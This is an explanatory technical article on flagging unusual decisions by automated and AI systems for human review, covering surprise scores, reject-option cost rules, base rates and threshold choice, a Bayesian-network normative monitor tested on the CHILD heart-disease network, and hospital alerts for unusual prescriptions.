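# Flagging an AI system's unexpected decisions for human review

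## How a decision can be checked against what was expected

Flagging for human review is a way to supervise an automated system that makes too many decisions for people to check each one. The system acts alone in ordinary cases and sends a person the cases that look wrong. To identify these, its designers add a second model that assigns a probability to each decision the system might make in a given situation. If the system chooses a decision with a low probability, that decision goes to a person, usually before it takes effect.

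In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow of IBM worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. Machine learning researchers have built on that work under the name "reject option" and, where an expert takes over the declined case, "learning to defer". Computer security researchers developed a similar idea separately. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces intrusion detection to a report by James P. Anderson, who suggested detecting the user of a stolen account by activity at odd hours or in odd volumes. In both fields, a check that catches most errors also stops many decisions that were fine, and someone has to review everything it stops.

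### The loop

Suppose a water utility uses an AI component to decide, every few minutes, whether to run the pump that fills a storage tank. The component reads the tank level, the time and other data, then proposes "on" or "off". Before the command reaches the pump, a second model, called the expectation model, assigns a probability to that command given the situation. Engineers can write this model by hand or fit it to past records. If the pump was off 98 times in 100 in the utility's records when the tank was 90% full late in the evening, the fitted model gives "off" a probability of 0.98 and "on" a probability of 0.02 in that situation.

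A rule can use a score computed from this probability. A common choice is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability. In base 2, "off" has a surprise of about 0.03 bits here and "on" about 5.6 bits. The logarithm is convenient because a monitor can score a whole night of commands by adding up the surprise of each one.

The system then compares the score with a threshold. With a threshold of 5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 32, it sends the command "off" straight to the pump. It flags the command "on" and escalates it to an operator, who can approve, change or reject it.

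While the operator reviews a flagged command, the pump needs a fallback. It can stop, hold its last state or switch to some cautious default. Leaving the pump off for ten minutes harms nobody if the tank is nearly full, but if the tank is nearly empty, it could be worse than carrying out the flagged command. The choice of fallback therefore determines much of the harm a flag can do, and how well the system keeps working while decisions wait for a person (its operational continuity).

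Some monitors check the results of a decision instead of the decision itself. After a system turns on the pump that fills a tank, the level in the tank should begin to rise. If it keeps falling, that is unexpected even if the command was ordinary. This check can reveal a broken pump, which checking the command alone would not. Its drawback is that the system has already acted, so the operator can only halt the action or undo it.

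### Unusual, uncertain and harmful

On Monday evening a fire crew draws heavily on the mains. The AI component receives the fire service's notices, but the expectation model does not. The component proposes switching the pump on while the tank is still 90% full, which gives a surprise of 5.6 bits. The operator gets a flag on a correct decision, so this is a false alarm. On Tuesday the level sensor sticks at 90% while the tank drains. The component keeps the pump off, with a surprise of 0.03 bits each time, and by morning the tank is empty. The operator gets no flag for this error because the expectation model read the same broken sensor.

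The command to run the pump on Monday was an out-of-distribution decision, meaning one that the expectation model considers improbable in its situation. An out-of-distribution input is something else: a situation unlike the data on which the AI component was trained, such as a night of −25°C in a town that has never had one. The decision on such a night may be perfectly ordinary. Hong and Hauskrecht (2015), in *MCODE*, express the difference in probabilities. Writing x for the situation and y for the decision, a search for unusual cases in general looks for low values of P(x, y), the probability of the two occurring together. A search for unusual decisions looks for low values of

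P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x),

where the division removes the rarity of the situation itself. They give the case of a patient with a rare disease whose diagnosis fits the symptoms. The combination is rare, so a general search flags it, although the diagnosis is correct. The opposite mistake occurs with a moderately high dose of a drug, which looks common among all patients and is abnormal for a child.

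An expectation model that conditions on the situation is least reliable on unusual inputs, because when a situation x is rare, the estimate of P(y | x) rests on few or no records. That is a good reason to monitor unusual inputs separately, even in a system meant mainly to flag unusual decisions.

A decision can be uncertain without being surprising. With the tank at 60%, the component might give "on" a probability of 51% and "off" 49%. If the records are just as evenly split, either command has a surprise of about one bit and nobody would think it odd, even though the component is close to guessing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two grounds for declining to answer: ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between situation and answer, and novelty, where the case is too unlike the training examples.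 A monitor that does not use the component's output is easy to add to an existing system, but in practice it is useful almost only for detecting novelty. To detect ambiguity, a monitor normally needs the component's own confidence, and is then only as reliable as that confidence.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" because the picture contains whatever features separate dogs from cats. Measuring how far an input lies from the training data inside the network does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance score ranked a dog as more unfamiliar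 than an image of a known class with a probability of 0.537, where chance would give 0.5. Training had not required the features that tell a dog from a cat, so the network had not learned them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting wrong outputs as two tasks, though engineers often use the same score for both.

None of these probabilities measure how much harm an error would cause. Running the pump when the tank is full sends some water down an overflow pipe, while leaving it off when the tank is empty leaves a town without water, yet the two errors could be equally likely and equally surprising. Someone has to specify the loss from each error separately before a system can sensibly decide which cases a person should review.

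### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule weighs the chance of error against the penalty for declining to answer. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and a declined case c, which is between 0 and 1. If the most probable answer has a posterior probability (its probability given the evidence) of P, giving that answer has an expected penalty of 1 − P. The machine should decline when 1 − P exceeds c, which means when P is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the machine answers only when P is at least 0.9.

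The rule charges a flat price for a declined case and leaves no room for the reviewer to get it wrong. Real reviewers do, so the calculation needs one more term. Let p be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, L the loss from an error that stands, r the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and c the cost of the review together with the delay. Carrying out the decision without review has an expected cost of pL. Escalating it costs c for certain, plus p(1 − r)L for the errors that the reviewer lets through. Escalation is cheaper when

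pL > c + p(1 − r)L, which simplifies to p·r·L > c.

The left side is the loss that a review is expected to prevent. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on learning when to consult experts, states the general principle that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. The formula reduces to Chow's rule when L = 1 and r = 1.

Suppose an error costs 500 euros, reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, and a review costs 5 euros including the delay. If a decision has probability p of being wrong, reviewing it saves 350p euros on average, so the system should escalate any decision with more than about a 1.4% chance of being wrong. Even a decision that is 98% certain to be right should therefore be reviewed. If reviewers corrected only 20% of the errors they saw (r = 0.2), the threshold would rise to 5%, because each review would prevent less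 loss on average. The formula also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly overturned 1% of the correct decisions they saw, at the same loss of 500 euros, the threshold would double to about 2.8%.

These quantities can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that depends on the situation. For the utility, c(x) would be lower when an operator is already at the desk than when one has to be woken.

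The hardest quantity to obtain is p, the probability that a decision is wrong. Surprise does not measure this probability, as Monday and Tuesday showed, so escalating everything above 5 bits may not match the 1.4% rule. Estimating p requires past decisions that someone has checked for correctness. If one in twelve of the commands above 5 bits turned out to be wrong, then p for that group is about 8%. This estimate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones.

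Errors in p matter because Chow proved his rule optimal on the assumption that the probabilities are exactly right. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that with estimated probabilities the rule may not be optimal at any threshold. If a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too many decisions for the first class and rejects too many for the second. Fumera and his colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on satellite-style images of farmland, with 10,944 pixels in five classes such as potatoes and carrots. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to report accuracy, which favours the method with more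 thresholds to adjust. The size of the improvement is therefore less well supported than the explanation of why a single threshold can fail.

### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

A system might make 100,000 decisions a day, of which 500 are wrong. If its monitor catches 80% of the wrong decisions and falsely flags 2% of the correct ones, it flags 400 of the 500 wrong decisions and 1,990 of the 99,500 correct ones. Reviewers therefore receive 2,390 flagged decisions, only about 17% of which are wrong, and the monitor misses 100 errors.

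Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(error | flag) = P(flag | error) × P(error) / P(flag) = 0.8 × 0.005 / 0.0239 ≈ 0.17.

A flag raises the chance of error more than thirtyfold from 0.5%, but five flags in six are still false alarms because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1. People who reason from the 80% alone and forget how rare errors are commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

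The problem was worse in Axelsson's own subject, intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering detection from 100% to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, so in his setting the share depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Axelsson expected that a security officer who mostly saw false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even with time to investigate each one. He offered no measurements for this, though he noted that burglars were said to tamper with electronic alarms in the daytime, when the staff were used to false ones.

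At three minutes each, the 2,390 reviews take about 120 hours a day, which is a full working day for fifteen people with no breaks. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, they fix 280 of the original 500. The remaining 220 are the 100 that the monitor missed and the 120 that reviewers approved. At the prices above, the reviews are still worthwhile because they cost 11,950 euros and prevent losses of 140,000 euros. But 44% of the errors remain, more than a reader would expect from the claim that the monitor "catches 80% of errors".

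### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold on surprise catches more errors but also flags more correct decisions, which adds to the reviewers' work. For a given monitor, no change of threshold can both catch more errors and reduce that work. Only a better expectation model or better information can do that. The table shows the same 100,000 decisions at three thresholds. The detection rates in the top and bottom rows are invented, but they fall off as real ones do.

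| Setting | Errors caught | Correct decisions flagged | Flags a day | Share of flags that are errors | Missed errors | Review hours | Errors put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 60% | 0.4% | 698 | 43% | 200 | 35 | 210 |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 2,390 | 17% | 100 | 120 | 280 |
| Low threshold | 90% | 6% | 6,420 | 7% | 50 | 321 | 315 |

Moving from the middle row's threshold to the low threshold in the bottom row costs more than it saves. It adds 4,030 flags, of which only 50 (1.2%) are errors, below the 1.4% at which a review pays for itself. The extra reviews cost 20,150 euros and prevent losses of 17,500 euros. The average over all flags in the bottom row does not show this, because 7% of them are errors, well above 1.4%. Whoever sets a threshold therefore needs to look at the cases just on either side of it.

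Review capacity, the number of cases that people can examine properly in a given time, often determines the threshold. A team of five, each with seven hours a day for reviews, can handle only the high threshold. Some designers accept this limit openly and give the system a set budget of alarms. They can still use the formula to calculate what the shortage of reviewers costs. Among the flags between the high and middle settings, 5.9% are errors, so each review would cost 5 euros and prevent about 21 euros of loss, which means this team should hire more reviewers.

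Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal when capacity is limited. They compared three aims: to minimise total loss when each rejection adds a known loss, to automate as much as possible within a target error rate, and to make as few errors as possible while automating a fixed share of cases. In all three, the best strategy is to rank cases by expected loss and reject those above a cut-off, choosing at random if necessary among cases exactly at the cut-off. Only the position of the cut-off differs. A team that reviews the 698 riskiest cases each day therefore needs a score that ranks cases correctly, whereas a team that applies the 1.4% rule needs calibrated probabilities.

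A fixed daily quota still ignores how many cases are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) let a language model answer questions and send doubtful ones to experts who may have a backlog. Each waiting question adds a penalty for every round it waits. If the experts finish at most one question per round, the total penalty for clearing a backlog grows roughly with the square of its length, so a queue of 20 adds nearly four times as much as a queue of 10. The best rule is to escalate when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for the review plus that for the extra waiting one more case will cause. The same answer might therefore go to an expert when the queue is short but straight to the user when it is long. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the queue into account lowered the total penalty when experts fell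 behind, and made no difference when they could finish each case before the next arrived. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, so it probably overstates the savings.

Missed errors are also hard to count. In the work of Saketos and colleagues, the algorithm receives feedback on whether an answer was correct only if an expert has seen it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same gap on social platforms, where human moderators judge only the posts that an algorithm has sent them. If a system overestimates its accuracy on some type of case, it stops escalating those cases and then receives no evidence that could correct the mistake. To prevent this, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues uses the lowest accuracy still compatible with the evidence, so it escalates unfamiliar types of case until enough reviews have come back. A simpler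 remedy is to review some unflagged decisions at random, but this also takes a lot of time because missed errors are rare. In the example with 100,000 decisions, about one unflagged decision in a thousand is wrong, so a reviewer would need about 50 hours to find each missed error.

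## A Bayesian network that checks a diagnostic system

The water utility fitted its expectation model to old records, so the model could only reproduce past practice. Sometimes people want a monitor to enforce a rule that the records do not contain. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, gives the example of a system that recommends treatments. Its developers train it on data from several hospitals to make it accurate in general, and then it is used in one hospital that has its own protocols. A recommendation that would be fine elsewhere may break them. The staff cannot simply write the protocols into the system because it is a black box, meaning that they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other.

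Annet Onnes worked on this problem at Utrecht University with Mehdi Dastani and Silja Renooij. They proposed leaving the black box unchanged and putting the local rules into an expectation model that people can read.

### What happens and what ought to happen

Monitors usually rely on a descriptive model, which is built mostly from data and gives the probabilities of what normally happens. The Utrecht design needs a prescriptive (or normative) model, which gives low probabilities to what ought not to happen. Suppose doctors at a hospital have for years given a painkiller to 80% of patients with back pain, whether or not their kidneys were weak, and the hospital then bans it for patients with weak kidneys. For a patient with back pain and weak kidneys, a descriptive model fitted to the old records gives the painkiller a probability of 0.8, so the monitor passes a recommendation to prescribe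 it. A prescriptive model that includes the ban gives it a probability near zero, so the monitor flags the recommendation. Expectations learned from past clinical decisions, the subject of the next section, are descriptive. The two kinds of model can coincide, as Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023) note in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, because a rule that everyone follows also describes common practice.

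Onnes saw little use in learning the prescriptive model from data, since that would produce another model of the process the AI system already models. The expectations have to come from people, and the monitor checks only whether an output meets them. For example, a bank that wants to monitor whether an AI system makes fair loan decisions must first decide what counts as fair.

### What a Bayesian network contains

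The group used a Bayesian network as its prescriptive model. A Bayesian network is a probability model in the form of a graph. Each node is a variable, such as a disease or a symptom, and an arrow from a disease to a symptom means the probability of the symptom depends on the disease. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete case.

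In an example network, one arrow runs from infection to fever and another from infection to cough. One patient in ten has the infection. Fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected patients, and cough occurs in 70% and 10%, respectively. The probability that a patient has the infection, a fever and a cough is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability that a patient has both symptoms without the infection is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045. The posterior probability that a patient with both symptoms has the infection is therefore 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.0045), or about 93%.

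Experts can write such a network by hand, and a doctor can look up and dispute any number in it. In the Utrecht design, the network contains the black box's inputs and output, and context variables that the black box lacks, such as those a local protocol refers to. The monitor enters the context first, so all the probabilities in the scores below are conditional on it.

### Likelihood and conflict

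The scores come from anomaly detection, the search for behaviour that departs from normal. As Onnes and her colleagues recount, Johansson and Falkman (2007) trained a Bayesian network on the normal behaviour of ships and flagged any behaviour that the network gave a low probability. Nielsen and Jensen (2007) looked for contradictions between sensor readings in production plants.

The score for ships is the likelihood, Pr(v), where v is the whole case. The monitor flags the case if Pr(v) is at or below a limit that experts chose. Such a limit is hard to choose because any one combination of many uncertain findings is improbable, as Laskey (1991) points out in *Conflict and Surprise*. If a patient has 100 independent findings and each has a 0.9 probability of taking its most common value, even the most ordinary patient has a likelihood of about 1 in 38,000. Likelihood also doesn't distinguish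 rare cases from wrong ones. In the infection network, fever with a cough has a probability of 0.0605 and fever without a cough 0.0645. A limit on likelihood would treat the two patients almost alike, although fever and cough fit together and fever without a cough is mixed evidence.

The score for production plants addresses this weakness. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, defined the conflict between findings as

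confl(v₁, …, vₙ) = log [Pr(v₁) × … × Pr(vₙ) / Pr(v₁, …, vₙ)],

with the logarithm in base 2. The numerator is the probability that the findings would have if they were unrelated. Findings that belong together occur jointly more often than that, which makes the score negative however rare they are. A positive score suggests a contradiction, so zero is the obvious threshold. Fever with a cough scores log₂(0.125 × 0.16/0.0605), or −1.6 bits. Fever without a cough scores +0.7 bits.

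Jensen and colleagues tried the score on a part of the large medical network MUNIN that deals with a thumb muscle. They asked the network's builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of normal findings. To their surprise, these findings gave a conflict of 23.3 bits, which they traced to one place in the network. Andreassen then realised he had given them a wrong value, 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the score fell to −1.5.

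A score just above zero is much weaker evidence than a score of 23.3 bits. The patient with a fever and no cough scores +0.7, and more than 6% of all patients have that combination. Laskey constructed a small example in which a correct model gives a positive score 55% of the time, though the score never exceeds about 0.03 bits. But if the model is right, the probability of a score above K bits is at most 2 to the power −K, which is about one in ten million for 23.3 bits.

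Even a large conflict score may come from a rare case instead of a mistake. Jensen and colleagues imagined a Mr Holmes whose burglar alarm goes off while a seismometer in his house registers no vibration from either a burglar's footsteps or an earthquake. The conflict score is 4.5 bits. A flood, with a prior probability of one in a thousand, could have set off the alarm. They showed that a hypothesis H explains a conflict away if log[Pr(H | findings)/Pr(H)] is greater than the conflict score, and for the flood this value is 5.6. A system can do this calculation for every variable in the network, so it could send a reviewer the possible explanations along with the flag.

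Jensen's score can also miss a conflict. In *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, Kim and Valtorta (1995) built a fictional cancer network in which a positive palpation, a sign of breast cancer, is associated with women and diabetes with men. For a patient with a positive palpation, a positive X-ray and diabetes, Jensen's score is −0.8 bits, which indicates no conflict. Jensen compared the network with a model that treats the findings as unrelated. Kim and Valtorta instead compared it with a simplified version that left out factors such as age and gender, and got a score of +0.5 bits, which indicates a conflict between the findings.

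### Removing the conflict among the inputs

When Jensen's score is applied to an AI system, it mixes two things. The inputs may contradict each other, perhaps because a patient is unusual or a measurement is wrong, and the output may contradict the inputs. Only a contradiction between output and inputs counts against the AI system. Onnes and her colleagues therefore subtracted the conflict among the inputs i₁, …, iₙ from the conflict among the inputs and the output o together:

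IOconfl(o, i) = confl(o, i₁, …, iₙ) − confl(i₁, …, iₙ) = log [Pr(o) Pr(i) / Pr(o, i)].

The separate probabilities of the inputs cancel, leaving only Pr(i), the probability of all the inputs together. Since Pr(o, i) = Pr(i) Pr(o | i), the score also equals log[Pr(o)/Pr(o | i)]. It compares the probability of the output before and after the inputs are known.

Suppose two test results each occur in 10% of patients but occur together in only 0.1%. Their conflict is log₂(0.01/0.001), or 3.3 bits. The AI system proposes a diagnosis whose probability rises from 20% to 40% when the monitor enters both results. IOconfl is log₂(0.2/0.4), which is −1 bit, so the diagnosis fits the results. Jensen's score for the results and diagnosis together is 2.3 bits, and a monitor that used it would flag the diagnosis because the test results conflict with each other. A person may still want to know about that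 conflict, but it calls for a separate check on the inputs.

IOconfl is positive whenever the inputs have made the output less probable than it was before, which is a poor reason to flag a decision. In the infection network, the probability of "no infection" starts at 90% and drops to 63% for a patient with a fever and no cough. "No infection" is still the most probable answer, but a threshold of zero flags it.

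### The dynamic threshold

Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, replaced zero with a threshold that they derived from the way the AI system chooses. They assumed that it always returns the output it considers most probable. If there are r possible outputs, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/r, because r probabilities that were all smaller could not add up to 1. (In the cost formula of the previous section, r stood for the share of errors that reviewers correct.)

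Now suppose that the monitor's network agrees exactly with the AI system. Then Pr(o | i) lies between 1/r and 1, so the ratio Pr(o)/Pr(o | i) lies between Pr(o) and r·Pr(o). The group assumed that the AI system is accurate in general, so a monitor that agrees with it has no reason to flag. A ratio above r·Pr(o) can occur only if the two disagree, for instance because the context has changed the probabilities. The rule is therefore to flag an output when

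IOconfl(o, i) > log(r·Pr(o)).

They call the threshold dynamic because it varies with the output and the context. But Pr(o) appears on both sides and cancels:

Pr(o)/Pr(o | i) > r·Pr(o), which simplifies to Pr(o | i) < 1/r.

The prior therefore has no effect on the decision, as long as it is not zero. The monitor flags an output whenever that output's posterior probability is below 1/r, which is equivalent to a fixed surprise threshold of log₂ r bits (1.6 bits for three possible outputs). The context affects the decision only by changing the posterior.

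Two cases with three possible diagnoses show how the thresholds differ.

| Prior | Posterior | IOconfl | Dynamic threshold | Flag at zero? | Flag at dynamic threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.74 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.85 | Yes | No |

The dynamic threshold gives the more sensible answer in both rows. In the top row, the inputs support the diagnosis, but the other two diagnoses share the remaining 70%, so at least one of them is more probable. In the bottom row, the inputs count against the diagnosis, but no other diagnosis can be more probable.

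The rule is also very lenient. A posterior below 1/r guarantees that some other output is more probable, but a posterior above 1/r guarantees that no other output is more probable only when there are two outputs. With three diagnoses, one at 35% passes even if another has 60%. With twenty, the monitor flags a diagnosis only if its posterior is below 5%. If the posterior were a calibrated probability that the output is right, the rule for three outputs would let through decisions with up to a 67% chance of being wrong. The water utility, at its prices, would have reviewed any decision with more than a 1.4% chance of being wrong. The formula log(r·Pr(o)) does not include the costs of false alarms and missed errors, although the group says the choice of score and threshold should depend on them.

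### The CHILD experiment

Onnes and colleagues compared the rules on CHILD, a 20-variable network built by hand from the knowledge of experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It gives a preliminary diagnosis of congenital heart disease in babies from information that another hospital reports by telephone. The output was the disease, with six possible values. The inputs were four reported findings: grunting, carbon dioxide level, chest X-ray and signs of an enlarged left ventricle. The context was the baby's age and whether it had suffered birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen at birth.

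The group simulated the black box by summing out every variable in CHILD except the four inputs and the disease. This left a model with the same probabilities but without access to the context. They paired each of the 40 possible input combinations with its most probable disease under the simulated system, then placed each pair in six contexts, which made 240 test cases.

Jensen's score with a threshold of zero flagged 28 of the 240 cases, IOconfl with a threshold of zero flagged 12, and IOconfl with the dynamic threshold flagged 5. Together they flagged 38 different cases, but only six were flagged by more than one method and only one by all three. At least four of the five cases flagged with the dynamic threshold were also flagged by one or both of the other methods, but neither of those methods flagged all five.

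One set of findings, which included a patchy X-ray, led the simulated system to diagnose Fallot, a heart defect. Jensen's score flagged this diagnosis in all six contexts. IOconfl was zero or below in all of them, so the conflict must have been among the findings themselves. The dynamic threshold flagged the diagnosis only for babies up to three days old with birth asphyxia. For these babies, the findings had not made Fallot less probable, but its posterior was still below one in six. The top row of the table shows the same pattern.

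The experiment shows that the methods differ and that the dynamic threshold responds to context. It cannot show which method catches more real errors, because nobody labelled the cases as right or wrong. The group says that finding this out would take a paediatric cardiologist and an assessment of CHILD itself. The test was also limited because the simulated system came from the same network as the monitor, so it could go wrong only by not having the context. A real black box might have learned from bad data or picked up on an irrelevant detail in an image.

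The counts do not give an alarm rate either. Five flags in 240 cases is about 2%, but the cases are a list of possible combinations, and very rare ones count as much as common ones. In a clinic, the rate would depend on how often each combination occurred. CHILD also describes how diseases and findings occur together but contains no hospital protocol, so the experiment tested the scores but not the idea of putting norms into a network.

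### Writing the norms and keeping them current

Putting norms into a network raises a problem that CHILD doesn't have. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, but any number of outputs can be acceptable. For example, a protocol might allow three of four treatments, and doctors' preferences might give those three probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The dynamic threshold of 1/4 would then flag the third treatment even though the protocol allows it. To avoid this, the experts would have to give the permitted treatments equal probabilities or use a separate variable for whether a treatment is acceptable.

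They also have to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 of them. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999) describes this as a major obstacle to building a model for cancer treatment, and proposes a scale marked with words and numbers on which experts can quickly record their estimates.

The Utrecht group returned to this problem in *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* (Onnes, Dastani and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from "idioms", reusable pieces of graph for common patterns of reasoning, and shows that the same graph can produce different reasoning depending on its probabilities. In its example, lung cancer and coronary artery disease can both cause chest pain. With one set of probabilities, learning that a patient with chest pain has lung cancer raises the probability of coronary disease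 from 30% to 35%. With another set, it lowers the probability from 52% to 29%, as expected when one disease already explains the pain. A monitor that used the second set would accept a diagnosis of coronary disease at 52% and flag it at 29%. The paper therefore adds constraints to each idiom to rule out unintended patterns of reasoning.

*Maximum Entropy-Based Quantification for Probability Elicitation in Bayesian Networks* (Onnes and Renooij, 2025) presents a method in which experts state only the constraints they are sure of. The method fills in the remaining probabilities with the values that add no further assumptions, and the experts then correct this first version. The paper illustrates this with an example, so it remains unclear how much time the method would save a hospital.

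Protocols also change. According to Utrecht University's staff page *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc*, one aim of the project was to let the people concerned update the constraints and see which of them the AI system was breaking. But someone has to check the network again after each edit. Kwisthout and Renooij (2025), in *Inverse Marginalisation for Safely Expanding Bayesian Networks*, observe that people are reluctant to update a clinical system after its validation, especially if it would need a new certificate. They give a way to add variables to a network without changing the probabilities of the old ones, and an algorithm that flags updates that may be unsafe. This would help a hospital add a new test result, but it would not help much with a new ban on a treatment that the network used to allow, because the ban requires changing the old probabilities.

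### Larger systems and real ones

CHILD is small, and calculations become harder in larger networks. In the worst case, the time to compute a posterior rises exponentially with the size of the network, but it rises only linearly if the graph has a small treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables are connected. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) proves that, if a widely used conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can be efficient on arbitrary networks without this property. Engineers therefore try to give each variable few parents, which also keeps the tables short. For large networks, *High-Dimensional Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Bayer, Moffa and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that divides the problem into smaller parts.

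The AI system's inputs may be a bigger obstacle than the calculations. The Utrecht design assumes that its network has the same inputs as the black box, or that they can easily be translated. In CHILD, the X-ray is a single variable with five values, because a person has already reported what the picture shows. A system that reads the X-ray itself starts from a huge number of pixels, and no expert could write probability tables for them. A person or another AI system would first have to turn the picture into findings, and a mistake at that stage would mislead the monitor as the stuck level sensor did at the water utility.

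The project ended in September 2025. Renooij's *Publications*, which runs into 2026, lists later papers on building, extending and tuning Bayesian networks, but none of their titles suggests a trial of the monitor on a working AI system. Others have developed Bayesian networks for hospitals, but the one for emergency departments in *Promedas* (2025) helps doctors with diagnosis and does not check another system's output. Nobody has yet reported how many false alarms the Utrecht monitor would raise in a hospital, how many errors it would miss or how long doctors would need to deal with its flags.

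## Hospital alerts for unusual prescriptions and treatment orders

Hospitals have tried this kind of monitor mostly on doctors' decisions, not AI systems' decisions. The method is the same for both, because an expectation model takes only the situation and the decision as input, whoever made the decision. Experts wrote the norms in the Utrecht network, but developers fit the hospital models to past patient records and treat departures from usual care as possible mistakes.

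Most hospital software checks orders against fixed rules, for example by warning a doctor who prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Experts have to spend time writing each rule, and it catches only the errors they thought of. Rules can also raise so many false alarms that doctors start to ignore them all, which is known as alert fatigue. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) cites studies of drug-safety software in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Milos Hauskrecht's group at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to add alerts that didn't need hand-written rules.

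### From patient records to an alert

The group used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients at a large teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They took a snapshot of each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day, which gave 51,492 snapshots. They labeled each one with whether the patient got each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs in the next 24 hours. Leaving out an order therefore also counts as a decision, so the system can flag a forgotten drug as well as an unusual one.

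Each snapshot summarised the whole hospital stay up to that morning in 9,282 numbers, plus details such as age and sex. A test with numerical results, such as a platelet count, contributed 28 numbers, including the latest value, the change from the previous value, and the highest and lowest values so far. Each drug contributed four, such as whether the patient was taking it and the time since the first order.

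They then trained a separate model for each possible order on the patients from 2002 to 2004. Each model was a support vector machine, which finds the weighted sum of features that best separates patients who received the order from those who did not. The group converted this sum into a probability by checking how often past patients with similar sums had received the order. Because few facts matter for any one order, they limited each model to 15 tests, drugs or procedures.

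The anomaly score of a decision y for a patient in state x is 1 − P(y | x). It ranks decisions in the same order as surprise does, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to 2.3 bits. The group calls this method conditional outlier detection.

A decision raises an alert only if it looks unusual given both the patient's state before the decision and the patient's state the next morning. The alert score is the lower of the two anomaly scores. Suppose a patient has low potassium and the model gives a potassium supplement a probability of 0.92, but nobody orders one. The omission's first anomaly score is 0.92. If the probability is 0.85 the next morning, the alert score is 0.85. If new results show that the potassium level has recovered, and the probability drops to 0.3, the alert score is 0.3.

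The second score removes alerts that later events have made unnecessary, but it also delays every alert until the next morning. The doctor's decision stands in the meantime, so care continues. However, the alert comes too late to prevent a mistake from causing harm within hours. Hauskrecht and his colleagues acknowledge that 24-hour steps are poorly suited to fast-acting emergency drugs such as epinephrine.

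### How doctors judged the alerts

The group tested the method on 1,608 patients from 2005 and 2006. They looked for three kinds of possible mistake: a missing test, a missing drug, and a drug the patient was still getting when similar patients would not be. Of 1,149 models, they kept the 706 that predicted doctors' orders reasonably well.

Scores differed so much between orders that, with a single threshold, most alerts would have involved a few tests and drugs. The group therefore set a separate threshold for each order, allowing at most its 20 highest-scoring cases and excluding any with an alert score below 0.15. From the resulting 4,870 candidates, they chose 222 alerts on 100 patients. Fifteen doctors with experience of such patients reviewed the alerts, working in groups of three, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of the three doctors judged it useful.

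| Kind of alert | Useful, all scores | Useful, scores of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | 67 of 101 (66%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| Drug continued | 32 of 66 (48%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Missing drug | 22 of 55 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All | 121 of 222 (55%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

Among these 222 alerts, a threshold of 0.8 would have cut the false alarms from 101 to 33, but also the useful alerts from 121 to 66. The score is a fairly weak guide to usefulness. A randomly chosen useful alert scored higher than a randomly chosen false alarm only 64% of the time.

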